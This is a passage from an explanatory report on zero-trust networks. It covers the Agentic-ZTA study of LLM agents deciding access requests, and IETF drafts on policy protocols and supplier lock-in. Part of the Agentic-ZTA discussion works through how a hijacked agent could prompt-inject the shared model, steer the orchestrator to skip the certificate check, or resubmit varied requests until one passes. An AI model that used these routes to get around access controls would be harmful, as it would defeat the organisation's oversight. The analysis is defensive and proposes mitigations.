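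Administrators also need a way to repair the controller. If their only route to it runs over the overlay, an outage locks them out as well. An emergency account that works over the underlay avoids this, but the overlay's policy does not govern it, so any use of it should set off an alarm.

### Letting AI models make the decision

Roy, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-ZTA*, go further than automating the administrator's work and have AI models decide whether to grant each request. Their system has nine agents, which are differently instructed uses of one copy of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. A request goes through these steps:

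1. The enforcement point holds the request and adds details about the session, device and certificate.
2. An orchestrating agent consults one or more of three core agents, which cover identity, certificates and known threats. If any of them objects, the system refuses the request.
3. Otherwise, the orchestrator consults some of five supporting agents, which cover data access policy, regulatory compliance, the state of devices, activity logs and security events.
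4. An ordinary formula combines the answers, and the system grants access if the result reaches the threshold for that part of the network.

Each agent retrieves up to five relevant rules from its own collection before answering. It returns a trust score s and its confidence c in that score, both between 0 and 1. The combined score is the average weighted by confidence:

T = Σcs / Σc

In the paper's example, the threshold is 0.70 for a low-sensitivity zone and 0.85 for a high-sensitivity one.

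As in other score-based engines, high scores can outweigh a serious objection, and weighting by confidence makes this easier here. If three agents give a score of 1 with full confidence and a supporting agent with half that confidence gives a 0, T is 3/3.5, or about 0.86, and the request still passes, even in the sensitive zone.

Roy and colleagues tested the system on a simulated military network that several allies share, with drones, ground sensors and command servers. They wrote 160 artificial requests. Half came from drones and other devices with valid credentials and healthy software, and the system was supposed to allow these. The other half had faults such as failed multi-factor authentication, outdated software or several sessions open at once.

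The system decided 95 per cent of the requests correctly. It wrongly allowed three and wrongly refused five. (The paper's table of results adds up to 78 forbidden and 82 permitted requests instead of 80 of each, which would barely change the error rates.)

The researchers also wrote the same policies as if-then rules. These made no errors on the 160 requests and took 0.7 milliseconds per request, while the AI agents took between 46 and 134 seconds. The AI system took 82 minutes to answer 50 requests sent at once. It ran without a graphics processor. Using one would probably make it much faster, but the researchers did not test this.

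Such delays also undermine the system's continuous checking. The design re-examines each session every ten minutes. At the highest measured rate, 0.61 requests a minute, the prototype could complete about six checks in ten minutes. A company with 20 agents and one open session each would need 20 checks in the same period, in addition to handling new requests. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype is too slow for real-time enforcement.

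Roy and colleagues argue for AI models mainly because the system can adapt quickly. An administrator has to write, test and deploy a new rule before a rule-based system can respond to a new kind of attack. In Agentic-ZTA, someone adds the new policy or threat report to the collection of texts, and the agents can use it for the next request. Roy and colleagues report that changing the data-sharing rules altered a decision without retraining. The agents also explain their decisions in ordinary language, and they might recognise a danger that no rule describes.

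The 160 requests provide no evidence for that last advantage, because the if-then rules caught every forbidden one and so none posed a threat outside the rules. Adding a policy as text is quicker than writing code, but a person still has to decide what the policy should be, and a model may misread it.

A contained agent could also try to persuade the model behind the decision-making agents. Each decision-making agent reads details of the request, and a hijacked agent may control some of them, such as the request's stated purpose. All nine agents use the same model, so wording that misleads one might mislead the others too. An argument would not affect if-then rules, which compare fields with fixed values. Roy and colleagues did not test prompt injection, and they list it among the open questions.

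The paper argues that a compromised agent could at worst block access, because it can't grant access alone. The orchestrator seems to be an exception, since it chooses which core agents to consult and an answer from just one is enough to satisfy the formula. In the paper's example of a permitted request, the orchestrator did not consult the certificate agent. A hijacked agent that influenced the orchestrator's choice might avoid the one check it would fail.

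Even without persuasion, a hijacked agent could keep varying its request to get it approved, whereas an if-then rule gives the same answer each time. The system wrongly allowed 3.75 per cent of the forbidden requests. If each version independently had that chance of passing, at least one of 100 would get through about 98 per cent of the time. Real attempts would not be independent, and the system could lock the agent out after a few refusals.

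As with a score-based engine, an organisation can limit the model to refusing or closing paths that fixed rules allow, so a hijacked agent would gain no access beyond what those rules allow by persuading the model. The organisation would keep some of the model's ability to react to new threats, but people would still have to approve new access.

### Dependence on one supplier

If a supplier's controller has a serious flaw or a long outage, customers may be unable to switch to another supplier. Rose and colleagues explain that products often store data and rules in proprietary formats, so a customer might have to replace equipment or translate its whole policy. They advise considering the cost of switching and the supplier's security before buying.

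Liu, Yang and Zhang (2026) describe the technical cause in *Zero trust standards in IETF*. No standard defines how an enforcement point requests a decision and how a policy engine replies, so the two can rarely communicate if they come from different suppliers. Organisations therefore tend to buy all the parts from one company. They may also end up with one system for employees and another for programs. Liu and colleagues, from Pengcheng Laboratory in China, give as one example an AI agent that books travel and needs access to the interfaces of an airline, a hotel and a payment company.

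Their draft is part of a discussion at the IETF about a Zero Trust Control and Policy Protocol (ZTCPP). They propose standards for three kinds of communication:

- An enforcement point would request a decision in a common format, and the policy engine would grant access, refuse it or ask for stronger authentication.
- Security tools, threat feeds and identity providers would send warnings to the policy engine in a common format.
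- The policy administrator would tell the enforcement point how to set up a session, and would deliver any short-lived credentials.

A customer could then replace a flawed gateway without replacing the controller. The customer could perhaps also require two policy engines from different suppliers to approve access to its most sensitive services, so that a flaw in one engine would not be enough to open a path. But a flaw in the standard could affect every supplier that followed it.

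*Zero-Trust Negotiation Protocol (ZTNP)* (Miller, 2026) addresses the separate problem of how one program can check another's security before working with it. Suppose report-agent wants to use a tool server. The agent sends the server a random number, and the server replies with a signed assessment of its own security, tied to that number. The agent checks the signature and compares the assessment with its own policy. If both pass, it issues a short-lived permit that works only within their current TLS session. Either side can demand such evidence from the other.

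ZTNP assumes that two programs can already connect, whereas ZTCPP concerns whether a path should exist. Griffiths (2026), in *ZTNP / ZTIP*, considers them complementary, because a ZTCPP policy engine could use ZTNP's assessments as evidence. ZTNP also copes better with an outage, because a program checks signatures against keys it has already stored and doesn't have to contact a central server for each session. However, an assessment may be out of date, and assessors may disagree about the same program. A good assessment also doesn't show that an agent is free of hostile instructions.

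Neither proposal is close to becoming a standard. *Call for Presentations* (Griffiths, 2026), an email thread, lists the talks for a side meeting on ZTCPP in Shenzhen in March 2026, including talks from Pengcheng Laboratory, China Telecom and NetFoundry and one on the Cloud Security Alliance's work. The IETF mailing list on the subject opened in April and received 15 messages that month, but had received no more by June. Participants had planned another meeting for July, but no working group seems to have formed.

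The current draft by Liu and colleagues expires on 15 November 2026 unless they renew it, and Miller's expires on 29 October. Both are individual submissions, which anyone can make and which carry no IETF endorsement. In August, Rama Hebbar submitted a third proposal, *Zero Trust Secure Layer (ZTSL) Protocol Specification* (2026), which would build identity and device checks into every message. For now, a company that wants to be able to leave its supplier has to make its own arrangements, for instance by keeping its policy in a format it controls and practising the move to another product.
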